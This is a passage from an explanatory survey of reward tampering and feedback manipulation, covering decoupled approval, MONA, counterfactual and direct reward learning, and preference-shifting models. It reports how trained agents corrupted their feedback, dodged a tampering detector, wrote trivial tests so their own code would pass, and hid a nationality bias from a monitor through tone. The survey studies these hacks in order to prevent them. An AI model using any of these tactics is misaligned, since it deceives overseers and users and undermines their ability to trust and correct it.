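This result holds whatever the size of the offset, and nobody has to notice the tampering, whereas penalties work only for the kinds of tampering that the evaluator recognises. But the proof holds only on average, so a large offset can still push any single update in the wrong direction, and the extra noise can slow learning.

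In terms of the path test, the query can affect the recorded rating only through the person's approval of it. The action taken can still affect the rating through the corruption, but training gives it no credit for this effect. Farquhar and colleagues later recast the method as a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a protected variable.

### Two actions

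Suppose the trip assistant can either do good work, which has a true approval of 6, or take a second action with a true approval of 3. Taking the second action also adds 5 to whatever rating arrives at that step. There are four possible combinations:

| Action taken | Recorded rating if the query is about good work | Recorded rating if the query is about the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 6 | 3 |
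| Second action | 11 | 8 |

An ordinary learner always gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so it receives only the 6 and the 8. It therefore rates the second action higher and takes it more often.

If a decoupled learner gives the two actions equal probability, all four combinations occur equally often. Its ratings for good work average (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5, and its ratings for the second action average (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. Both averages are 2.5 too high, but the gap between them is 3, the same as for true approval. More generally, if the assistant takes the second action with probability q, both averages rise by 5q and the gap stays the same.

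If a single parameter sets the log-odds of good work against the second action, the average update is q(1 − q) times the gap. When the two actions are equally likely, the ordinary learner moves by an average of 0.25 × (6 − 8) = −0.5, towards the second action, while the decoupled learner moves by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, towards good work.

If the boost applies only to queries about the second action, the 11 in the table becomes a 6 and the other entries stay the same. Ratings for good work then average 6, and ratings for the second action average 3 + 5q, which is higher when q exceeds 0.6. So if the assistant already takes the second action more than 60% of the time, decoupled training makes it take that action more often, while below 60% training moves it back towards good work.

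Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing", because they increase the observed feedback for queries about themselves. Decoupling still helps. The ordinary learner still receives feedback of 6 and 8, and moves towards the second action from any starting point. The decoupled learner does so only if its probability of taking that action starts above the threshold or random updates push it above. But the threshold is the true gap divided by the boost, so a boost of 30 would lower it to 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the guarantee holds with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

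### Correlation without a causal path

Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query separately was not enough for this algorithm, even when the corruption affected all queries equally.

But the policy changes during training, which can reverse the order of the two actions' average ratings. In the original two-action example, where the boost affects every query, suppose the assistant chooses the second action 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second half. Most of its queries about the second action come from the first half, when boosts are common, and most of its queries about good work come from the second half, when they are rare. Averaged over all of training, the recorded ratings are 7.1 for the second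 action and 6.9 for good work.

Within each half of training, the query and the action taken are independent, but across the whole of training they are correlated because the policy influences both. This confounding creates a tampering incentive even though the query has no causal influence on the corruption, so a path test applied to the query would not reveal it. Weighting each update by the inverse of the query's probability corrects this, because estimates for rarely queried actions then move as fast, on average, as the others.

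Uesato and colleagues tested the remedy in a toy environment with two actions and a corruption ten times as large as the difference in approval. They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted a run as a success if the algorithm favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it. Ordinary Q-learning on approval never succeeded. The decoupled policy-gradient algorithm, which needs no correction, succeeded in 95% of runs and failed only when its starting estimates made it hardly ever try the right action.

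They also generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruptions larger than the real rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of the approver's return in every environment, while the same agent without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

### Apples and blocks

The main experiment used REALab, a simulation by Kumar and colleagues in which the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes all later readings.

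In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

Approval in this experiment came from a neural network rather than a person. Uesato and colleagues first trained the network on a version of the task with a secure reward, then used its estimates of each action's long-run value as the approval signal. This signal neither rewarded nor punished agents for tampering by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value written to the blocks and the value read from them ever differed by more than 10. Each result is an average over two training runs.

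| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

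Tampering fell from 78% to 18% with the switch to approval and myopic optimization, and then to 6% with decoupling. Without decoupling, the approval agents gathered apples until a block happened to be on their route, threw it to get a high reading and went back to the apples. Decoupling removed the reason to throw the block. The fall from 18% to 6% is well beyond the variation between runs, which was under 3% for these agents, but the difference in return between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much. All the approval agents had high returns largely because the approver had already learned the task.

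In initial tests, the tampering detector caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that was not in its training data. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approval policy-gradient agent tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. For this task, the researchers had trained the approver to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough to stop a myopic agent from doing it. So decoupling seems to matter most when the approver does not recognise tampering and the agent can tamper during its normal work.

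The experiment is evidence about incentives under nearly ideal supervision. The approver was a fixed program, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval methods with which agents learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods did not use decoupling.

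### Later tests

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* later tested a related idea by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

When their own grades were the reward, the models learned to give themselves high marks. On a summarisation task, their reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05, and their self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92. Models with an external reward reached a quality of about 0.20, and their self-grades exceeded it by about 0.55. On arithmetic and film review classification, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the models with an external reward inflated their grades little or not at all.

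Uesato and colleagues use a different kind of decoupling, in which the rating is still the reward but is about a different action. The experiment disconnected the grade from the reward completely, which was possible because it had reference answers to score against. Its result supports the general claim that removing the path to reward reduces inflation. However, a lot of error can remain even without any incentive, and a person who relied on the second group's grades for summaries would have been badly misled.

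Heath (2026) asks in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* whether approval that depends on achieved outcomes weakens the protection that myopic training gives.

### When the approver is a person

REALab measures corruption as the difference between the feedback the approver gives and the feedback the agent receives. If a person replaced the neural network and the assistant talked them into giving a mediocre flight five stars, the measured corruption would be zero, because the assistant would receive the rating the person gave.

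The corruption function in the mathematical model also covers manipulation of the user. The guarantee can therefore extend to persuasion, but only if it raises every rating by the same amount.

Some influence on people is roughly like that. If the assistant's flattery makes the user more generous in general, every proposal might gain a star. The extra star cancels out in the average update, so decoupled training gives the assistant no reason to flatter. Real rating scales weaken this a little because they have a maximum. A generous user may give five stars both to a proposal that deserved four and to one that deserved five, so the assistant can no longer learn which was better, but this kind of leniency doesn't cause the worse proposal to be rated higher.

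Most persuasion is about something specific. Suppose the assistant books an airport hotel and tells the user how sensible airport hotels are. If this convinces the user, they will rate proposals for airport hotels higher, but not other proposals, which makes the booking a self-aggrandizing action.

It may also be worse than the one in the two-action example, where the boost lasted a single step, because a person who changes their mind may not change it back. If the message permanently raises the user's rating of airport hotels from 3 to 8, every later query about them gets an 8, however rarely the assistant books one. Good work still gets a 6, so training favours airport hotels from then on, and the 60% threshold no longer offers any protection. REALab could not test this case because, as Kumar and colleagues note, its blocks cannot give lasting boosts to particular actions.

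Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until he has seen enough of them to believe them, is in the same position. A decoupled, myopic recommender has no incentive to convert him, because it ignores the approval he would give afterwards. While he dislikes the theories, his ratings steer it away from them. But if it converts him by accident while exploring, he will approve of proposals to show him more, and training will follow his new ratings. Decoupling does not protect him from this, however the formal model represents his new beliefs. If they are part of the state s, then δ(s, k) is his approval in that state and counts as uncorrupted. If they are corruption that favours one kind of query, the assumption behind the proof fails.

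An agent can also influence the person more directly, through the query itself. In REALab, a query names one of the agent's possible movements, which cannot persuade anyone, but an assistant's query is a proposal in words that the person has to read. Suppose the assistant that failed to install a driver proposes to "finish the installation and tidy up the log". A user who doesn't know that tidying up means hiding the error message may give the proposal a high rating. Drawing the action separately or collecting the rating before the action does not help, because the misleading text is in the query, and the rating reinforces the query. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that approval is accurate.

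Decoupling can even make people easier to mislead. A user who has taken a flight knows whether it was late and whether the seat was cramped, but when rating a flight that the assistant did not book, the user has only the assistant's description and their own guess about how the trip would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may make approval harder to give. They suggest having AI systems help the supervisor, or having two systems debate in front of the supervisor, but did not test either.

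Christiano had seen the problem in 2014. Hugh might give a high rating to an action because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximises his approval might find such actions and take them. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so an agent built this way would not run one. For this to work, Hugh must be able to see the agent's reasoning in a form he can evaluate, and Christiano considered it an open question whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without internal goal-directed behaviour.

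When they announced their two papers, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described decoupled approval as closely related to Counterfactual Oracles, a design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke for systems that answer questions. Such a system never trains on an answer that its human supervisor has seen, so it cannot earn reward by persuading the supervisor. This works for a question like what a share price will be tomorrow, where a program can check the answer against the actual price. Approval cannot work this way, because someone has to read a proposal to approve of it.

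## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In REALab, most of the fall in tampering came from approval and myopic optimization, even without decoupling. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines the two in a training method. The method credits each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later, but not with rewards that arrive afterwards.

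### Two sources of foresight

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to plan because training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Blocking a camera may earn nothing at the time, but training reinforces it if later steps profit from it. When a MONA agent takes action a_i in state s_i, training credits the action only with

r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans in which the overseer sees the point of each step.

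*MONA* defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that gets a high return through at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. The method is meant to prevent these hacks even when the overseer can't recognise them. An overseer who doesn't understand why an agent is pushing a box in front of a camera has no reason to predict that the push will help, so the agent gets no reward for it.

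The path test gives the same result. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on that step's state and rewards, but not on later ones. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them. The MONA agent still has a control incentive on the approval, so it gains by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA has the overseer score the action the agent takes.

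### Easy tests, biased summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model responded to a request to sort a list by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned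 more measured reward, while MONA did better on a separate set of good tests. Both models had tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the model for writing them based on the points its code later earned by passing them.

The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at coding to leave much room for improvement. They think this instruction affected what the model explored, so the experiment shows that the incentive can produce the hack but gives little evidence of how often it would in normal training.

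In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

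The ordinary model scored close to the maximum of 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference.

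The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still used tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?*, which did not test MONA, used a similar loan task with a smaller model and simpler planted biases, such as approving every Canadian. It found that reinforcement learning taught the model to follow these biases.

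The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and the episode ends when a camera sees this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and score twice. Heath reports the final rates from data released with the original experiments. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that began training already blocking the camera every time, so it can remove a hack the agent has already found.

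The 99.9% figure depends on a very good overseer. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When they added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task reliably, and agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

### The cost, and the case for paying it

MONA agents usually earn less measured reward because they aren't trained to maximise the total. This is no loss when the extra reward comes from hacking, but MONA also rules out good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until they saw how the game developed, so an overseer would probably have given it low approval.

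In 2025, the researchers thought the benefits did not justify this drawback for the systems of the time, which did little serious reward hacking. Language-model agents now work on much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, describes attempted exploits that took more than 30 or 40 steps. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 tasks its developers audited, using between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, but none of the attempts earned reward. Long exploit attempts are therefore no longer hypothetical, although the benchmark doesn't show whether MONA would reduce them.

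*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of older safety gridworlds and found that reinforcement learning did not correct their reward hacking. This suggests that changing how training assigns credit, as MONA does, may not be enough by itself, though the study did not test MONA. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy but leaves training over several turns to future work. The direct evidence for MONA in language models still comes mainly from the two-step coding and loan tasks.

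### When the forecast comes from outcomes

Approval protects against multi-step hacks only if it is a forecast. If the overseer waits to see what an action leads to and then approves of it, a successful hack earns approval for the step that set it up. *MONA* describes six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | How a multi-step hack might earn approval |
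|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help them finish the task themselves | Very unlikely, but the agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Each step looks useful to the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor foresees high reward without explaining that a hack produces it |
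| The overseer finishes the task, and the result sets the approval | The agent nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | As in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method. The researchers also tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. Hacking returned in this version, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality, although nobody had trained the frozen model to look for such a signal. A slanted summary could sway a human reader in the same way without the reader noticing.

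In March 2026, Heath set out to test more of this range in Camera Dropbox by replacing the ideal approval with noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions. For the learned version, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

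The best run with learned approval had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to get two in. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and longer training might have taught it either to do the task or to hack. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

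Heath did not test the last three methods in the table, so the experiments don't show what happens as approval depends more on achieved outcomes. The classifiers also learned from examples already sorted into intended behaviour and hacks, which a real overseer may not have. Sorting them is easy when the hack is a box in front of a camera. The frozen-model experiment is better evidence about the danger, because its approval came from results alone.

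### Preparing a judge over several messages

Suppose the trip assistant sends two messages, and the user rates each one. It can start with a plain list of flights, which gets four stars, and then book a mediocre flight, which gets three. Or it can start by falsely warning that every flight on this route is terrible. The user finds this less helpful and gives it three stars, but now expects so little that the same booking gets five.

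Ordinary training adds the later rating to the first, giving 4 + 3 = 7 for the list and 3 + 5 = 8 for the warning, so it reinforces the warning. If the user expects the two opening messages to be equally useful for the rest of the task, MONA compares only the first ratings, four stars and three, and reinforces the list. It doesn't reward the assistant for lowering the user's expectations to get a better rating later.

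This protection disappears if a model trained on past conversations makes the forecast. Such a model could learn that bookings get five stars after a warning and three after a list. Adding its forecasts to the immediate ratings gives 8 for the warning and 7 for the list, the same totals as in ordinary training. *MONA* proves more generally that if approval equals the reward the best long-term policy would go on to collect, a short-sighted agent acts just like that policy. The paper presents this result as evidence that MONA can in principle be fully capable. But when the later reward is a rating from a person the assistant can influence, the best long-term policy may include manipulating that person.

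MONA also doesn't penalise influence. If the user finds the false warning helpful and gives it five stars, training reinforces the warning, and this also helps the booking. The blog post on *MONA* acknowledges that every step towards a serious multi-step hack might look best to people. It adds that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action that commits its later selves to them. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

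### Misleading the judge in one message

The assistant could instead put everything in a single message: "I've booked this one, and every other flight was far worse." If the claim is false but the user believes it, the message gets five stars at once, and MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training would. The researchers say their method does nothing about single-step hacks, and they name sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they already believe, as a problem it cannot solve.

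One argument for short-sighted training is that it leaves only single-step problems, which are easier to evaluate and usually do less damage. How well this holds depends on the size of the step. An assistant might hide a failed driver installation by redirecting the error message. If the redirection is a separate step, the overseer can ask what it is for and refuse to approve it. If the assistant puts the installation and the redirection in one long script, the overseer has to find the problem inside the script. Designers can shorten the steps of a computer task until a person can follow each one, but this helps less in conversation, where one false sentence may be enough to mislead someone.

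Giving the overseer more information is an obvious remedy, but it can also create new opportunities for hacking. *MONA* allows the agent to explain why its action is a good idea, but warns that this makes single-step hacking more likely. In the discussion under the *MONA* post, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, mainly to catch simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link. That would reveal little in the driver example, where the immediate result of the long script is a clean screen.

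A rater who waits longer will know more. *MONA* discusses a method by Liang and colleagues that reduces sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the response. But rating the outcome also rewards earlier actions that shaped the outcome or the rater's view of it. This is the multi-step incentive that MONA removes. The MONA researchers prefer to keep relying on the rater's forecast and to use other methods against single-step deception, such as giving raters better tools for checking work.

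Even honest forecasts may miss harm that builds up slowly. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that rewards for individual turns favour staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. It cites a reported case in which a user asked a chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, and the chatbot treated both as part of the story it was building with the user instead of slowing down. No reply in such a conversation needs to set up a later one. If the user likes each agreeable reply when it arrives, short-sighted training reinforces all of them, and the user's beliefs can drift far even though the system has no incentive to change them.

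## Judging by what people would have wanted if left alone

Decoupled approval and MONA both train on the feedback people actually give. If an assistant has changed a user's mind, even by accident, the training uses the changed opinion. Two other designs try to correct for such changes. Counterfactual reward scores real outcomes by the rule people would have set if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Direct learning treats the rule the user intends as a hidden fact and their feedback as evidence about it.

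### Counterfactual reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect the message. If it has to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it has to maximise the reward that someone would have written by then if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write its own message, but the agent would learn nothing from it about what would otherwise have been there.

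Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which a "safe policy" replaces leaving the agent switched off. Designers choose this policy in advance and don't optimise it. The agent learns from experience how users revise the reward rule, predicts which rule they would have set under the safe policy, and scores the actual results of its actions by that rule. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the rule to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

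The causal influence diagram for this design has two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward depends on the actual outcome and the counterfactual rule. The agent's actions affect the actual outcome, but no arrow leads from them to the counterfactual rule. Actual feedback affects the reward only by informing the agent's later choices. If rules are private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is therefore to make it more informative about the counterfactual rule.

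Suppose the trip assistant's safe policy is only to list flights and hotels by price. Talking the user into liking airport hotels then doesn't raise the assistant's score, because a user who had seen only the list would not have come to like them. But if the counterfactual rule counts the stars the real user gives, the assistant can still raise its score by persuading that user.

### Direct learning

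A direct learner has no separate reward rule to tamper with. It starts with a probability for each rule the user might intend, θ*, and updates these probabilities when it receives feedback, D:

P(θ* | D) ∝ P(D | θ*, s, a) · P(θ*)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that a user who intended θ* would give this feedback in state s after action a. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its estimate of θ*.

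None of the agent's actions can change θ*. Feedback matters to the agent only because it guides later actions, so here too the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to learn more from it. A direct learner would therefore not visit the "fool" who always says that the user wants rocks. The fool says this whatever the user wants, so the likelihood is the same for every θ* and the agent's estimate doesn't change. A direct learner that knows how the fool behaves is also safe if it meets the fool by accident, unlike a TI-ignoring agent.

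Both designs also let an agent plan for corrections it expects. For example, a direct learner that suspects the user wants only a million diamonds has a reason not to start the unstoppable diamond-making process. Everitt and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty could make agents more careful about side effects.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues give general definitions of learning that an agent can't steer. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, while medicine gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say.

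| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be banker or doctor | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the career, but not the odds |
| The mother banker, the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h must have the form

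P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ. When the parents answer independently, the process fails this test. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the facts about the parents don't settle the child's career until the child picks one of them.

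Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that being unriggable isn't enough. A coin flip decides which side an agent plays, and the agent is supposed to get 1 point if that side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to get the point if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the point will depend on white winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

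Riggable learning can make an agent do worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child adopts. If the mother is sure to say banker and the father is sure to say doctor, the child still asks the mother, because banking yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and medicine yields only 1.

The researchers also trained simple agents in a grid version of this example, where each move costs 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said doctor. An agent that hadn't asked split its reward evenly between the two functions, so going straight to the money seemed worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It learned never to ask, and its true reward was −0.1. A counterfactual agent, whose safe policy was to ask the mother, went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

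In another test, the parents' answers were independent. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0. These scores illustrate the definitions but don't show that counterfactual learning finds the right answer, because the researchers used the mother's answers as the standard of correctness. In a real system, the designers' choice of safe policy would set that standard.

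### The costs of looking past feedback

Both designs give the agent an incentive to gather information. This is usually helpful, because an agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could also interrogate the user by force. Making an agent uninfluenceable stops it from steering what it learns, but doesn't stop it from learning faster by unacceptable means. These could be as ordinary as the trip assistant reading the user's private messages.

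Direct learning also depends on the designers' model of how feedback arises. The agent never observes θ*, so it can't learn from experience how feedback depends on it. The designers have to specify that likelihood. A common choice assumes that people are more likely to give a particular piece of feedback the better it serves their aims. Feedback from a manipulated person may not fit this assumption.

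Suppose the trip assistant thinks its user is equally likely to care most about price or comfort. In the designers' model, a price-minded user gives a cheap, cramped flight five stars 90% of the time, and a comfort-minded user does so 10% of the time. If the flight gets five stars, the assistant becomes 90% confident that the user is price-minded. But if the assistant's cheerful message would have led 90% of either kind of user to give five stars, the rating is no evidence of which kind this user is. The assistant's confidence should have stayed at 50%, but it can't detect the mistake from its own calculation.

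Counterfactual reward avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people set rules, and if people set them the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. That may be hard to establish for a person who has used the assistant every day for years, since there is little recent evidence of what they are like without it. Everitt and colleagues add that both designs can require a lot of computation.

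Either design can also ignore a sincere correction. A direct learner with a bad likelihood may treat a correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore one that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the trip assistant books a cheap flight from a distant airport, and the user, after a miserable bus ride there, tells it to count travel time. Under the safe policy, the assistant would only have listed flights and the user might never have taken that bus, so the assistant could ignore the correction and keep booking flights from that airport. People often correct a system because of something it has just done, so a counterfactual agent could discard some of the most useful feedback.

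Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent learns in one of these ways but plans as though the learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from changing that process. If the learning causes trouble, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current rule, making the agent TI-ignoring. This matters because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a great deal beforehand, even what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

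### When there is no single judgment to recover

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A counterfactual agent would estimate whether she would have changed her mind without it, and a direct learner would judge which request is better evidence of what she intends. But she may have sincerely wanted one thing then and another now, in which case her feedback can't reveal a single set of true preferences, θ*, because there isn't one.

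Carroll and colleagues therefore model a person whose standards can change and whom the system can influence. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can alter both the world and the person's cognitive state, θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including those the person spends in a different state. If no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the designers have to choose which reward functions to use.

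Carroll and colleagues' example of an AI personal trainer shows how much depends on this choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. At each step, the trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. If it nudges her, she is energised at the next step; otherwise she is tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to steps when she is tired. The table lists the eight objectives they compare, with the best policy for each over three steps if Diana starts out tired.

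| Objective | Standards that score each step | Best policy for Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | Nudge | Often pays for changing people |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Nudge | Ignores objections she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Leave alone | Locks in early standards |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at that step without the AI | Leave alone | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
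| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Designers have to pick it |
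| ParetoUD | Every set she could have, all of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, three nudges earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, against 30 for leaving Diana alone. Final reward uses energised Diana's scores for all three nudges, which total 300, while initial reward uses tired Diana's, which total −300. Natural shifts reward also gives −300, because Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer. ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) rules out nudging because tired Diana prefers inaction. Energised Diana would score three steps of inaction at −300, but inaction always passes because ParetoUD compares each policy with inaction.

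A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His scores are exactly the same as Diana's, with conspiracy theories in place of nudges, so a system whose objective relies on the scores alone will either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone. Many people would want to help Diana and protect Bob, although Carroll and colleagues note that nudging Diana could be paternalistic. They accept that the problem arises partly because the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but doubt that designers could elicit and represent everything relevant in practice.

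Objectives that leave Bob alone can still lead to bad influence in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but does nothing about it. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it and score each step of his new life at −10. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all favour pushing him into poetry, because they use the ambitious Derek's standards. Natural shifts reward is close to counterfactual reward with inaction as the safe policy. It removes any benefit from changing Derek's standards, but the plan that scores best by his unchanged standards makes him miserable.

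Under ParetoUD, the assistant leaves Derek alone, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can sometimes encourage a change. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would disagree about which career is better depending on which one he or she had taken up, but in both cases would prefer either career to staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

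Even this cautious objective, ParetoUD, can favor questionable influence. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. By Charlie's original standards, this is an improvement, from −1 to 0, and by his anxious standards, drinking two units is also better than drinking one. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should therefore frighten him, although the anxious Charlie scores his own situation at −5. The test compares outcomes under each set of standards separately and doesn't count what Charlie loses by moving from one set to the other.

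Inaction is also hard to define for a system that always has to act. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues define it as ranking content by upvotes, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### Whose standpoint should count

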